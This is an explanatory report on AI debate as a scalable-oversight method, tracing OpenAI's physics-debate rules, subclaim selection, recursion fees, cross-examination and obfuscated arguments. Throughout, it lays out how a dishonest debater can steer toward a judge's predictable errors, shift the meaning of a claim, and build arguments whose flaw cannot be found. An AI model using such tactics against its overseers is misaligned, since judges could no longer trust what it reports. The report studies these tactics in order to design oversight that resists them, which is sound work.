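# Who chooses the disputed subclaim in a recursive AI debate

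## How a debate narrows to one disputed subclaim

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work is too long or too difficult for people to check. Two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed it as a training method. Two copies of a model play a zero-sum game against each other, and ideally the model learns that honesty is the best way to win. Whether it does depends on the proposal's central claim, that lying in such a game is harder than refuting a lie, which the paper left to be tested by experiment.

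AI debate is modeled on the game of Go. A novice cannot tell whether a champion program's move is good, but can have a second copy of the program play against the first from that move on and count the score at the end of the game.

Legal drafting shows why someone might want to narrow a debate to one subclaim. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) considers a language model that writes contracts. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions, so someone has to vouch for every passage, but paying lawyers to read a whole contract to grade a single training example would cost far too much. This is an example of scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI with only a little human judgement.

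In this report, "debate" means debate before a judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes this from another technique called debate, in which several models discuss a problem in turn and then vote. In the experiments behind *When does debate help a weak judge?*, debate helped some weak judges on code and logic problems, such as Claude Opus 4.5 judging Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash judging Gemini 3.1 Pro. Other judges did not improve, some because they only summarised the critic's reasoning and some because they were already as good as the critic. One opening speech from the critic worked as well as a full exchange with rebuttals. These results are decent evidence for having a critic, but they don't yet support the long, many-layered debates that the theory is about.

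### One path down the tree

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from code review. One AI system, the claimant, has written a large change to a program and maintains that the change is correct. A second system, the challenger, objects that one function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The claimant answers by tracing the function through that input step by step. The challenger objects to one step, a call to a library (ready-made code that the program uses), on the grounds that the library does not behave as the trace assumes. The claimant cites the library's documentation, and the challenger replies that it describes a different version from the one installed in production. The judge, who need not have understood the rest of the code, then looks up the installed version, and whichever debater was right about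 it wins the whole debate.

This exchange is part of a larger tree of claims that nobody draws in full. The top claim, that the change is correct, rests on smaller claims about what each function returns. Each of these subclaims rests on the steps of a trace, and each step rests on further facts about libraries and versions. The leaf questions at the bottom are small enough to put to the judge directly. The debate follows one path from the top to one leaf and leaves the rest of the tree unexamined. Irving and colleagues argue that a path chosen by strong opponents is still evidence about the whole tree, much as an amateur can watch one game between two professionals and see which of them is probably better. This works only if debaters can't hop between arguments, so the rules count switching to a new line as admitting defeat.

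If the claimant offers q subclaims in each round (the width) and the debate lasts d rounds (the depth), the full argument has up to q^d leaf questions. With ten subclaims a round, three rounds give 1,000 leaf questions and six rounds give a million, but the judge rules on only one of them in either case. In an online comment, Irving describes debate as a way to speed up a large computation, in which the debaters choose where to branch instead of doing the exponential work of taking every branch.

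The claimant also does less work. An AI system may reach its answer through steps that no person could assess, but it could expand each one into a longer series of steps that a person could assess. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives a two-level example in which the answer takes 1,000 steps and each expands into another 1,000. Writing everything out would take a million steps. If the claimant writes the first 1,000 and then expands only the one the challenger picks, it writes 2,000.

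*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how few bits a judge needs to read to decide a debate about a logic circuit, assuming debaters of unlimited ability. The claimant writes down the output of every gate in a circuit of s gates, and the challenger names one gate as wrong. The judge reads the number of that gate, which takes log₂ s bits, and then three more bits for the claimed values of the gate's output and two inputs. For a circuit of about a million gates, the judge reads 23 bits, 20 of which identify the gate the challenger chose to dispute.

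### Dividing, selecting and ruling

People often say that the debaters "zoom in" on a flaw, a phrase that conflates three powers that different parties can hold.

The claimant has the power to divide the claim into subclaims, and asserts an answer to each. The result is called a decomposition. A rule fixed in advance determines how the answers combine. Under the protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), a claimant loses immediately if the asserted answers do not combine to give the claim. This requirement makes recursion possible, because if correct answers to the subclaims would settle the claim, and the claim is false, then at least one of the asserted answers must be false.

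The protocol's selection rule then determines who or what chooses the subclaim to debate next. In the code review, the challenger chooses. The logic of the tree doesn't require this, and a protocol could just as well let the claimant or a coin flip decide.

The judge rules only on the leaf question, where the debate ends. Suppose that the claimant's case contains one false subclaim among a hundred and the debate goes down one of the other ninety-nine. The claimant's answer to the leaf question may well be correct. If it is, even an infallible judge will rule for the claimant, and the case will be wrongly decided because the debate never reached the false subclaim.

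The power to divide an argument into subclaims can also give a claimant influence over which one is disputed. Even a claimant with no say in the selection determines the options, and can divide the argument so that the false subclaim looks like the others.

### Every subclaim, or most of them

How much the choice of subclaim matters depends on how the subclaims support the main claim. A proof needs every step to be correct, but a claim about the scientific literature may need support from only a majority of the published papers. Li and colleagues use the literature example to compare a claimant who counts two thirds of the papers in favour with one who counts 50 out of 99. The table includes both cases and an argument that needs all 99 subclaims. For each, it gives the worst-case chance that a challenger who picks a supporting subclaim at random will pick a false one when the main claim is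 false.

| What the claim needs | Subclaims asserted in support | Fewest that must be false | Chance that a blind pick hits one |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 99 | 99 | 1 | 1 in 99 |
| A majority of 99 | 50 | 1 | 1 in 50 |
| A majority of 99 | 66 | 17 | about 1 in 4 |

The gap widens with depth, because the challenger has to pick a false subclaim in every round. In the 66-paper case, a challenger who picks blindly through five rounds with the same structure reaches a false leaf about once in a thousand tries. When every subclaim is needed, the rate can fall to one in 9.5 billion. False subclaims are therefore much harder to find by chance when a claim rests on a long chain of necessary steps than when it rests on a broad majority, and the challenger needs to know where to look.

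In the version of debate proposed by Irving and colleagues, a debater has only to refute one of the opponent's points, whereas a team in human competitive debating loses marks for every argument it leaves unanswered. This rule lets a large tree of arguments narrow to one disputed line. They saw that it poorly suits cases built from many pieces of weak evidence, since any one piece is easy to refute. Their remedy was to make debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only when the debater has overstated their confidence in it. They also worried that a human judge might go on believing an emotionally convincing argument after seeing a less convincing one from the same debater refuted.

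### The 2018 theorem and the challenger it needs

The proposal came with a theorem from computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory problems demand. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. They gave the debaters unlimited computing power. A judge of this sort working alone can answer the questions in the class P. With one debater to supply a solution for checking, the judge reaches NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to verify. A second debater adds a further demand: there must be a first move such that, for every reply, the judge still accepts. With more rounds the alternation goes on,

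there is a move x₀ such that for every reply x₁ there is a move x₂ … such that the judge accepts,

and once the number of moves may grow polynomially with the question, debate reaches PSPACE. That is the class of all problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The theorem states that for any problem in PSPACE one can choose a polynomial-time judge so that optimal play in the debate yields the right answer. Perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns is one such problem.

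A small version of their prime-counting example shows how this works. There are six primes below 16, but suppose the claimant says seven. The claimant must split the range in half and give counts that add up to seven, and says four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. The first count is right (2, 3, 5 and 7) and the second is wrong (only 11 and 13), so the challenger selects the upper half. The claimant splits it again and says two from 8 to 11 and one from 12 to 15, and the challenger selects 8 to 11. The claimant then says one for 8 and 9 and one for 10 and 11, and the challenger selects the first pair. The claimant must now call either 8 or 9 prime, and says 9. Four rounds have narrowed sixteen leaf questions to one, and the judge, who has only checked sums so far, tests 9 and finds that it is three times three.

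Now suppose the challenger makes one mistake, selecting the lower half in the first round. The claimed count of four is correct there, so the claimant can tell the truth from then on, pass every check, and win with the false total of seven.

So the theorem relies on a challenger who can tell which half contains the false count. Anyone can do this for numbers below 16. For numbers of n bits there are 2^n candidates, and the best method that Irving and colleagues cite for counting the primes among them takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps, or about 10^60 for 400-bit numbers. If the claimant has miscounted a single number, choosing halves at random finds it with probability only 2^−n. Li and colleagues see the need for such a capable challenger as the weak spot of the original result, since finding the flawed subclaim may take vastly more computation than writing the subclaims down. Brown-Cohen and colleagues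 had objected in 2023 that the honest side might have to simulate an exponential number of steps. Trained models can't do that, unlike debaters with unlimited computing power, so the guarantee does not carry over to them. Irving and colleagues had offered the complexity results only as analogies.

### Two ways to gain by steering

A dishonest debater who can influence the path has two kinds of destination worth aiming for.

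A debate can narrow to the wrong subclaim when the challenger cannot find the flaw in an argument. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe arguments that both debaters know to be wrong although neither can say where. Suppose that, in a code review, the finished program plainly gives wrong results, but the claimant defends it with a trace of several thousand plausible steps. The challenger knows the trace contains a bad step but has to guess which one it is, and will most likely pick a sound step. The judge then correctly rules that the step is sound, and the faulty program passes.

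The debate can also end at a leaf question that the judge gets wrong, which can help either side. A judge can look up which version of a library is installed, but may misjudge whether two processes could ever write to the same record at the same instant, so a challenger attacking a correct program might do well to steer the debate there. Irving (2025) points out in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* that even if a judge errs on only a small fraction of the questions people normally ask, debaters may learn to produce leaf questions that fall mostly within that fraction. An accuracy score from ordinary questions would then overstate the judge's reliability in the debate. The danger is greatest where errors follow a pattern that debaters can learn, and Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that the biases of human evaluators can produce such systematic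 errors.

The one experiment that Irving and colleagues ran in 2018 gives a small example, though it used pixels rather than subclaims. Two debaters saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing six of its pixels to a judge, a neural network that saw only those pixels. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one fixed in advance. Letting opponents choose the pixels helped a great deal. The judge named the right digit 59.4 per cent of the time from six random pixels, whereas the honest side won on 88.9 per cent of the images when the debaters chose. But the judge's mistakes on random pixels were spread fairly widely over the digits, while the liar's successes were concentrated on 8 and 9, because this judge readily mistook a 5 for an 8 or a 4 for a 9. Irving and colleagues suspected that the rules of the game were the cause. Debaters could reveal only pixels that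 belonged to the pen stroke, so the honest one could not show the judge an empty spot where an 8 would have had ink.

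## OpenAI's physics debates and their rules for choosing a subclaim

In the second half of 2019, a small team at OpenAI tested debate with people standing in for the AI systems. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues explain why with the example of a hired physicist. Someone who pays a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson will get lazy and wrong answers, and someone who rewards a superhuman AI system the same way can expect no better. Rules that get correct answers from a human expert when the judge knows little physics might therefore also work for training AI systems. Failing to find such rules for people would be a bad sign for finding them for AI systems.

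The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need little mathematics but still confuse most people. In one, the reader has to say whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside melts. It stays the same. Two debaters who understood the physics argued before a judge who did not. One was honest throughout, and the other defended a clearly worse answer. The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time, in at most ten minutes. They wanted lying to be a clear disadvantage in these debates, so a small statistical edge for the truth was not enough.

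The early debates fell short of this. Debaters took turns writing statements of up to 350 characters, and online crowd workers judged the transcripts. The workers tended to rush, so the team brought in better judges, who could also question the debaters. The debates remained unreliable even with very smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them, so careless judging wasn't the only problem. Barnes and colleagues argue from examples and give no win rates, and they played most of the debates among themselves. One example can show that a set of rules has a loophole, but it can't show how often debaters would find the loophole or that a new rule has closed it.

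### Changing the subject

A free-text debate has no rule for choosing the next subclaim, so any message can change the topic, and dishonest debaters turned out to be good at changing it. In one debate about icebergs, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied from place to place. The question was awkward for the dishonest debater, presumably because an air bubble is an extreme case of uneven density. The dishonest debater pretended not to know what "varying" meant, then asked why the honest answer was the same for two icebergs of different densities. The honest debater now had to clarify the first question and answer the second, while the judge had to remember that the first was still open. Judges found this hard to keep track of. Many debates never narrowed to a specific disagreement, and the debaters repeated their most persuasive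 lines in slightly different words.

A debater could also steer the debate without dodging anything. Often the dishonest debater broke the problem down in the wrong way and then filled in the breakdown with true claims. For the ice cube, they might argue that the water level falls because the meltwater takes up less room than the ice did, and because the air escapes and no longer takes up room under the water. Both claims are true, but the conclusion is false because the breakdown leaves out the part of the cube that stood above the surface to begin with. Once a judge has accepted the breakdown, the honest debater has to spend the debate attacking it and has little room left to present the correct explanation. Barnes and colleagues thought that debates went worse when the dishonest debater built the case and the honest one attacked it, so they made the format symmetrical. Both debaters moved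 at the same time, and each built a case and attacked the other's.

The team did not let the judge decide what to look at next, and Barnes explained why in an interview with Filan (2021). When two physicists each claim that the other has made a mistake, a listener who knows no physics can only guess which accusation to follow up. The debaters know which mistake is real, and a selection rule is meant to use that knowledge.

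### The rules at the end of 2019

Under the structured rules that replaced free text, each debater is both a claimant and a challenger. A round begins with a claim and an objection to it, and each debater defends one of them. Each debater supports their position with two to four subclaims, and the whole argument must fit in 250 characters.

Each debater then writes any number of objections to the other's argument, within another 250 characters. An objection can concern either a single subclaim or the way the subclaims fit together. Each debater then concedes or contests each objection to their own argument. (The rules call contesting an objection "challenging" it.) A conceded objection becomes part of the argument it criticised. One of the contested objections becomes the subject of a new round, and whoever wins that round wins the debate.

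The debate ends after a fixed number of rounds, or earlier if no contested objections remain. The judge then reads the last round, with the earlier ones for context, and decides whether the claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection or without it. The judge is told that exactly one debater is trying to be truthful, and so should rule against a debater when there is good evidence that they lied, and accept as true anything both debaters agree on. Spotting a lie is much easier than weighing two long cases against each other. However, the instruction would be false in any training run where both debaters lie.

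### When the liar chooses

Barnes and colleagues had not settled who chooses among the contested objections, so to be conservative they let the dishonest debater choose. This rule is only possible in an experiment, where the organisers know who is dishonest. But it is a sensible stress test, because an honest debater who wins even when the opponent picks every subclaim should also win under any milder rule.

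A dishonest claimant who could choose any subclaim would send the debate to a true one in their own argument, defend it easily and win, as happened in the prime-counting game when the challenger picked the wrong half. Under the 2019 rules, nobody can select a subclaim unless the opponent has objected to it. If the honest debater objects only to the false subclaims, the dishonest debater can't move the debate to a true one. But an honest debater who is unsure where the flaw lies may be tempted to object to everything, which would make the true subclaims available again.

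The dishonest debater can also avoid scrutiny by objecting to the honest argument. Suppose the honest debater correctly argues that the water level stays the same because a floating object pushes aside its own weight of water, melting doesn't change the weight of the ice, and the air weighs next to nothing. The dishonest debater objects that the first subclaim fails for hollow objects. The honest debater can't concede this without undermining the argument, so contests it, and the dishonest debater selects that dispute for the next round. The debate is now about Archimedes' principle, which a lay judge may find harder to check than the gap in the dishonest argument. The dishonest debater can repeat this in later rounds, so the whole debate can take place inside the honest argument, at its hardest points, and never reach the flaw in the dishonest one.

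Suppose that an honest argument has four subclaims a round and runs three rounds deep, which gives it 64 leaf questions, and that the judge has a 5 per cent chance of getting each one wrong, independently of the rest. If the path is chosen at random, the judge will rule wrongly 5 per cent of the time. But if a dishonest debater chooses the path and can predict the judge's mistakes, the debater will win whenever the judge would get at least one of the 64 questions wrong, and the chance of that is 96 per cent. With two subclaims a round, there are only eight leaf questions and the chance falls to 34 per cent. Narrower arguments give the dishonest debater fewer questions to choose from, though each subclaim then has to cover more of the argument.

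A dishonest debater can also benefit from a weak objection. Barnes and colleagues point out that a debater with a 10 per cent chance of winning has reason to raise any objection with a better chance of success.

The dishonest side also faced no penalty for the bad argument it left behind. Replying to abramdemski (2020) in *How should AI debate be judged?*, Christiano explained that under the 2019 rules, once a debate moved to a different question, the judge completely ignored the original disagreement. A debater could therefore open with an indefensible claim, win a side issue and take the whole debate. He said that newer rules would return to the original debate afterwards, let both sides argue again, and eventually penalise whoever had made the indefensible claim.

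### A coin and then a fee

Outside an experiment, a selection rule has to work without anyone knowing who is lying. In their account of the 2020 work, Barnes and Christiano describe the option of letting both debaters propose which subclaim to debate next and picking one of the proposals at random.

With a fair coin, the dishonest debater makes at least one of the choices in a three-round debate with probability 1 − (1/2)³, or 7/8. The harm from one choice depends on which claim the debater picks. If the dishonest debater attacks a true claim in the honest argument, they must support the attack with answers, at least one of which must be bad. The honest debater can challenge that answer the next time they win the coin toss, so the dishonest choice only wastes a round.

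A single choice is enough for the dishonest debater if it comes in the last round, because it determines the leaf question the judge sees. The chance of getting that last choice is one half, however long the debate. An earlier choice can also be enough if it leads into a part of the argument so intricate that the remaining rounds can't reach anything the judge can check. And if the honest debater has mistakenly disputed a true answer, the dishonest debater needs to choose that dispute only once, because it can tell the truth from then on.

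The coin also created a new problem, which Barnes and Christiano call looping. A dishonest debater can keep sending the debate back to the same question whenever the coin falls the right way. If the flaw lies three choices down and every dishonest choice returns the debate to the start, the honest debater has to win three tosses in a row, which takes 14 rounds on average. If the flaw lies ten choices down, the average is 2,046 rounds. A real debate would hit its limit long before that and end without a result. Barnes told Filan that the team worried about forced draws as much as about dishonest wins, because a method that mostly produces draws is useless.

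OpenAI's remedy was to make debaters give up a little of their score to choose the next subclaim. At the end of each round, both debaters say whether they are willing to do this to continue. If neither is willing, the debate ends. If only one is, that debater loses the points and chooses. If both are, one of them is picked at random.

The fee works because only the honest side can expect to earn it back. Suppose winning is worth 100 points and each choice deducts five. An honest debater who needs three choices to reach the flaw loses 15 points but wins 100, for a net gain of 85. A dishonest debater who keeps asking the same question loses five points each time and never finds a mistake, because the honest argument has none. The fee also helps an honest debater with a sound case when the other side has confused the debate and wants to stop there, because the honest debater can always accept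 the fee and continue for another round.

It is less use against a dishonest debater who wants to steer towards a question that the judge will get wrong. If both sides are willing to pay, the coin is back, and so are the odds of seven in eight. Could a higher fee keep the dishonest side out? Take the simplest case, where the honest debater needs d choices to reach the flaw, is sure to win on reaching it and gets nothing otherwise. If the prize is V and the fee is c, the honest debater will pay only if

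dc < V.

Now suppose that one well-placed choice would raise the dishonest debater's chance of winning by g. The fee deters that choice only if

c > gV.

Both conditions can hold only when g is smaller than 1/d. In a debate that needs ten choices, a flat fee large enough to deter a dishonest choice that adds more than ten percentage points to the chance of winning would also deter the honest side. Barnes and Christiano call these fees recursion payments. They work well against time-wasting but do little to stop a debater from exploiting a known weakness in the judge.

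The fee is deducted from a debater's score, and the 2020 rules changed how debaters earned that score. If an honest debater correctly gives a claim a 98 per cent chance of being true and a dishonest one says 99.99 per cent, the dishonest answer will look better 98 times out of 100. Debaters who care only about how often they win would learn to exaggerate. Barnes and Christiano therefore used a scoring rule that measures how strongly the outcome favours one stated probability over the other, and trained debaters to maximise their expected score. On a logarithmic scale, the exaggeration gains about 0.02 points each of the 98 times the claim is true and loses about 5.3 each of the other two times, so it lowers the expected score.

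*Debate Minus Factored Cognition* proposes a different penalty, for losing an exchange. In an ordinary zero-sum debate, a dishonest player does best to fight every honest argument to the end, however slim the chance of success. Under the proposed scoring, a player gains one point for an apparently decisive refutation and loses two for suffering one, and anyone may concede at any time. The loss has to be larger than the gain because the debate might end at any moment, and with equal stakes a player would always gamble on having the last word. According to a later amendment, the essay gives little reason to prefer this scoring. If a dishonest player can always find another convincing reply, the judge cannot tell honest play from dishonest play under any scoring.

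### When every subclaim is true

The right to choose a subclaim doesn't help an honest debater when all the subclaims are true. In the misleading argument about the ice cube, the meltwater does take up less room than the ice and the air does escape, so an honest debater who had to pick one of these claims would lose. The 2019 rules already allowed objections to the structure of an argument. The 2020 rules made this a standing part of every argument by adding what Barnes and Christiano call the meta-debate question: given the questions and answers in this round, which answer to the main question is better? The honest debater can choose that question and point out that some of the ice was above the water.

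This restores the condition that makes recursion possible. If the dishonest answer to the main question is worse, then either one of its supporting answers is bad or those answers don't favour it, and either flaw can be selected for the next round. So a debater can no longer protect a false conclusion by supporting it only with true claims.

A debater can still use a misleading framework, because the dishonest side also breaks down the question about the inference and may mislead the judge again. The meta-question also lets the dishonest side attack the honest argument's inference in every round, and the judge may find it harder to see that four claims together establish a fifth than to check any of the four. The honest debater can only take the debate to the meta-question when the selection rule allows it. If the coin goes the other way, the judge doesn't examine the misleading framework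 in that round.

### Questions to a saved copy

Vague wording lets a debater move the flaw in an argument after the opponent has chosen which subclaim to dispute. Suppose the dishonest debater says that there are five primes up to 10, three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10", when there are only four. If the honest debater disputes the second number, the dishonest debater can say that "between" includes 5, so the two primes are 5 and 7. If the honest debater instead disputes the addition because it counts 5 twice, the dishonest debater can say that "between" excludes 5.

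In one of the real debates, a dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases (it pushes aside more water), so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means the ice alone, its displacement does increase, but it doesn't follow that the water spills over. If it means the ice and the air together, the displacement does not increase. The debater used whichever meaning suited the part of the argument being challenged. Explaining this trick to a judge in 250 characters was difficult and did not work reliably.

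Barnes told Filan that she first wanted debaters to write down in advance every claim they might need, but the tree of possible claims was far too large. The solution grew out of a conversation with Chelsea Voss: save a copy of the debater at the moment of each statement. The opponent can later question that copy, which does not know how the debate has continued. The 2019 rules limit each question and each answer to 200 characters. A debater may ask the same thing about ten times and show the judge whichever answer is most useful. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so the judge spends time only on the answers that a debater quotes.

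A saved copy can't tailor its answer to the branch under dispute. If the copies consistently exclude 5 from "between 5 and 10", the honest debater disputes the count of two. If they consistently include 5, the honest debater disputes the sum. If their answers conflict, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. Through cross-examination, the honest debater thus learns which subclaim is false before having to choose one.

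In theory this makes debate much more powerful. Barnes and colleagues consider a computation of 2ⁿ steps, with intermediate states too large for the judge to read. The dishonest debater gives short descriptions of the start, the midpoint and a false end, so one half or the other must contain an error. In the first round, the honest debater can find out which by asking about one bit that differs between the midpoint that really follows from the start and the midpoint that would lead to the false end. But by the next round, all three descriptions may be so vague that a huge number of exact states fit each one, and no practical number of questions will show which half is wrong.

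A copy saved at the start of the debate avoids this problem. Its most common answers about each bit of each state amount to a commitment to the entire computation, even though nobody has written it out. The honest debater can keep halving the range until only one wrong step is left. The dishonest debater must then either defend that step or contradict the saved copy, and the judge can see either failure. With this addition, debate can settle every problem in NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. The 2018 version reached only PSPACE. Both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power.

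Cross-examination does not give the honest debater the right to choose, so knowing where the flaw is doesn't help if the coin or the fee gives the next choice to the other side. A copy can also evade a question by answering that it is badly framed. The honest debater can quote this answer to stop the opponent from relying on the claim later, but Barnes and colleagues thought that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the rule.

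They also doubted that training would reach a stable outcome. A dishonest debater benefits if its copies agree with each other but are unpredictable to an opponent that is also a copy of the same model. They compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two identical players. Partners lose unless they make the same move, and they have no secret way to coordinate. They believed that such a game has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that neither side would want to change.

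Nobody can save a copy of a person, so the human experiments needed substitutes for a saved copy. In one version, a debater who got an unexpected answer could take the debate back to the point where the ambiguous statement first appeared and choose differently. This relied on good faith, since a losing debater could go back indefinitely. In another version, each debater had a partner outside the room. If one side suspected the other of changing its story, the suspect's partner came in, read the debate only up to the disputed statement and answered the same question. The accuser's partner then tried to tell the two answers apart, and the accuser won the debate if the guess was correct. The team had not tested this version when they described it. A reader commenting on the write-up by Barnes and colleagues pointed out that a blind guess succeeds half the time, so any side with less than an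 even chance of winning should make the accusation whether or not it suspects anything.

The evidence for cross-examination is thin. Barnes and colleagues found that it looked promising in several practical examples, but those were debates between people using an approximation of the rule.

By the summer of 2020, the team accepted only judges who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong. For a harder test, Barnes used *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* that August to ask for volunteers who were good at physics, argument and deception to play the dishonest side against trained honest debaters. The judges would have five minutes and would rule only on the final round. The team thought that an honest debater with some practice, who understood why the better answer was better, should win. Barnes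 and Christiano's December report listed the problems they had met and the rules they had added, but gave no win rates. They also had no fix for flawed arguments in which neither debater could find the mistake, the problem that ended this line of work.

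## Obfuscated arguments: the honest debater may choose but cannot find the flaw

The OpenAI team wanted the honest debater to be able to choose the subclaim in every round without penalty, and wanted to stop the opponent from changing the meaning of a statement afterwards. Even if both aims were achieved, a dishonest claimant could still win with an argument whose one false step neither side can find. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. The honest debater can only guess which of its subclaims to dispute.

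Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong. A few flawed steps are enough to invalidate the argument, but it has so many steps that nobody is likely to find a flawed one by checking them at random. The honest debater can truthfully say only that any given step has a small chance of being wrong.

But a dishonest challenger can say the same about a long and correct argument. The honest claimant could answer that anyone looking for a flaw would have found it by now, but may not know whether this is true, or may know it and be unable to convince the judge. Whether the argument is correct or flawed, the judge hears one debater call the risk of a flaw in a complicated argument low and the other call it high. Every step the judge checks in the correct argument is right, and so is almost every step in the flawed one.

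### A number that both sides know is not prime

A calculation can prove that a number is composite (not prime) without finding its factors. By Fermat's little theorem, if 91 were prime, dividing 2^90 by 91 would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is 64, so 91 is not prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 7 and 13. The Miller–Rabin test, a refinement of this check, is fast even for numbers with hundreds of digits. Factoring such numbers is much harder. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that nobody knows a polynomial-time method for it, and that RSA encryption depends on this difficulty.

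Suppose a dishonest claimant says that a large number N, the product of two secret primes, is itself prime. Any composite number has a factor no larger than its square root, so the claimant divides the numbers from 2 to √N into q intervals and claims that each contains no factor of N. If all q claims were true, N would be prime. Exactly one is false, because only the smaller of the two primes lies between 2 and √N. The challenger picks an interval, the claimant splits it into q smaller ones and makes the same claim about each, and they repeat this until one number is left. The judge then checks whether that number divides N.

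The challenger has run the primality test and is certain that the claim about one of the intervals is false. But to pick that interval reliably, it would have to know roughly where the smaller prime factor lies. Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number whose smaller prime factor has at most 1,024 bits. A challenger who always picked the correct half of the range would find that factor in about a thousand rounds. Any reliable method of choosing the false subclaim would therefore also factor the number quickly, and neither debater has such a method.

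Barnes and Christiano didn't think this trick would defeat a real debate. The honest side's case is a proof that the primality test works, and the honest debater might persuade the judge that mistakes in such a proof are far easier to find than the factors of a huge number. An opponent's failure to find a mistake would then be evidence for the proof, while the challenger's failure to find a factor would mean very little. Barnes and Christiano were worried about arguments that are harder to recognise as misleading. Mathematicians, for example, have sometimes believed an incorrect proof for years.

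### How often a guess reaches the flaw

Suppose that each round offers q subclaims, that exactly one is false, and that the false one breaks down in the next round into q more with one false among them. A challenger who can't tell them apart picks the false one with probability 1/q. After a miss, the debate is in a part of the argument where everything is true, and no later choice can bring it back. After a hit, the challenger faces the same odds again. Reaching the false leaf takes d hits in a row, which has probability

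1/q × 1/q × … × 1/q = 1/q^d.

Counting the leaves gives the same answer, because one of the q^d leaves is false and a blind path is equally likely to end at any of them.

With ten subclaims a round and six rounds, the chance of reaching the flaw is one in a million. The challenger would need about 693,000 independent debates to have an even chance of reaching it at least once. Barnes and Christiano point out that anyone who could run that many debates could drop the rules, have both debaters write out their arguments in full, and run an automated checker over them.

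Partial knowledge helps less than one might expect, because the challenger needs it in every round. A challenger who picks the false subclaim with probability p each time reaches the false leaf with probability p^d. These are the results with ten subclaims a round:

| Chance of picking the false subclaim in each round | Chance of reaching the flaw in six rounds | Chance in ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
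| 10% (a blind guess) | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 billion |
| 50% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 53% | 35% |
| 99% | 94% | 90% |

The odds affect training as well as single verdicts. With a perfect judge, a challenger never beats a correct argument and beats the obfuscated one once in q^d debates, so the honest and dishonest claimants earn almost the same reward. A judge who wrongly rejected even one true leaf in a thousand would add noise far larger than that difference in reward.

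All of this assumes that a single flaw is enough to make the argument fail. Random choices do much better against an argument that fails only if many of its steps are wrong. The bare majority that Li and colleagues describe, 50 papers out of 99, is not that robust, since miscounting one paper could overturn it. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate may only be trustworthy for arguments small or robust enough that random choices would find a flaw.

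### A recipe using even odds

Factoring is a special case, but Barnes and Christiano also give a recipe that works for any false claim F. The claimant picks a proposition A that both debaters think is as likely to be true as false, and offers two subclaims, "A" and "if A then F". As logicians use it, "if A then F" is false only when A is true and F is false. Together the subclaims would prove F, so one of them must be false, but neither debater knows which. It is the first if A is false and the second if A is true.

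The claimant can defend any statement S in the next round by picking another even-odds proposition P and offering two more subclaims:

- if P then S;
- if (if P then S) then S.

The subclaims "if P then S" and "if not P then S" always prove S when taken together, so the claimant can't lose for offering subclaims that fail to add up to the claim. If S is true, both subclaims are true. If S is false, exactly one is false, because only one has a true condition. This is the first subclaim when P is true and the second when P is false.

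Defending A with B, and "if A then F" with C, gives four leaves. The table covers every case, given that F is false.

| Leaf | A true, C true | A true, C false | A false, B true | A false, B false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| if B then A | true | true | **false** | true |
| if (if B then A) then A | true | true | true | **false** |
| if C then (if A then F) | **false** | true | true | true |
| if (if C then (if A then F)) then (if A then F) | true | **false** | true | true |

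Each column has exactly one false leaf. If A, B and C are independent and each has an even chance of being true, each column has a probability of one quarter, so every leaf is equally likely to be the false one. Ten such rounds produce 1,024 leaves, of which 1,023 are true.

The claimant only has to keep finding questions that neither side can settle, and it can do this without knowing where the flaw is. Questioning a saved copy of the claimant works well against a debater who is hiding something, but it helps little here because the copy doesn't know where the flaw is either.

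The 2020 rules let the honest side record what it knew, because both debaters judged each of the claimant's subclaims on the assumption that the claimant's earlier answers were right. The challenger could give A a 50 per cent chance of being true and give "if A then F" no chance if A is true. The challenger could therefore record accurately that one of the two was wrong, but still wouldn't know which one to dispute.

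A judge might well be suspicious of leaves worded like those in the table, so Barnes and Christiano describe a version for ordinary language. The claimant looks for a subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough that assuming it makes the answer easier to defend. The claimant then argues for that subclaim in the same way. After many rounds, it is either defending something true or has collected so many false assumptions that it can easily support a false conclusion.

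### The physics arguments

As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this was possible for every physics question they were studying. They published argument trees for three of these questions, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. They saw no easy way to find the flaw in these trees except to look over every node (a single claim in the argument). At all the early branches, it was unclear which half of the tree contained the mistake.

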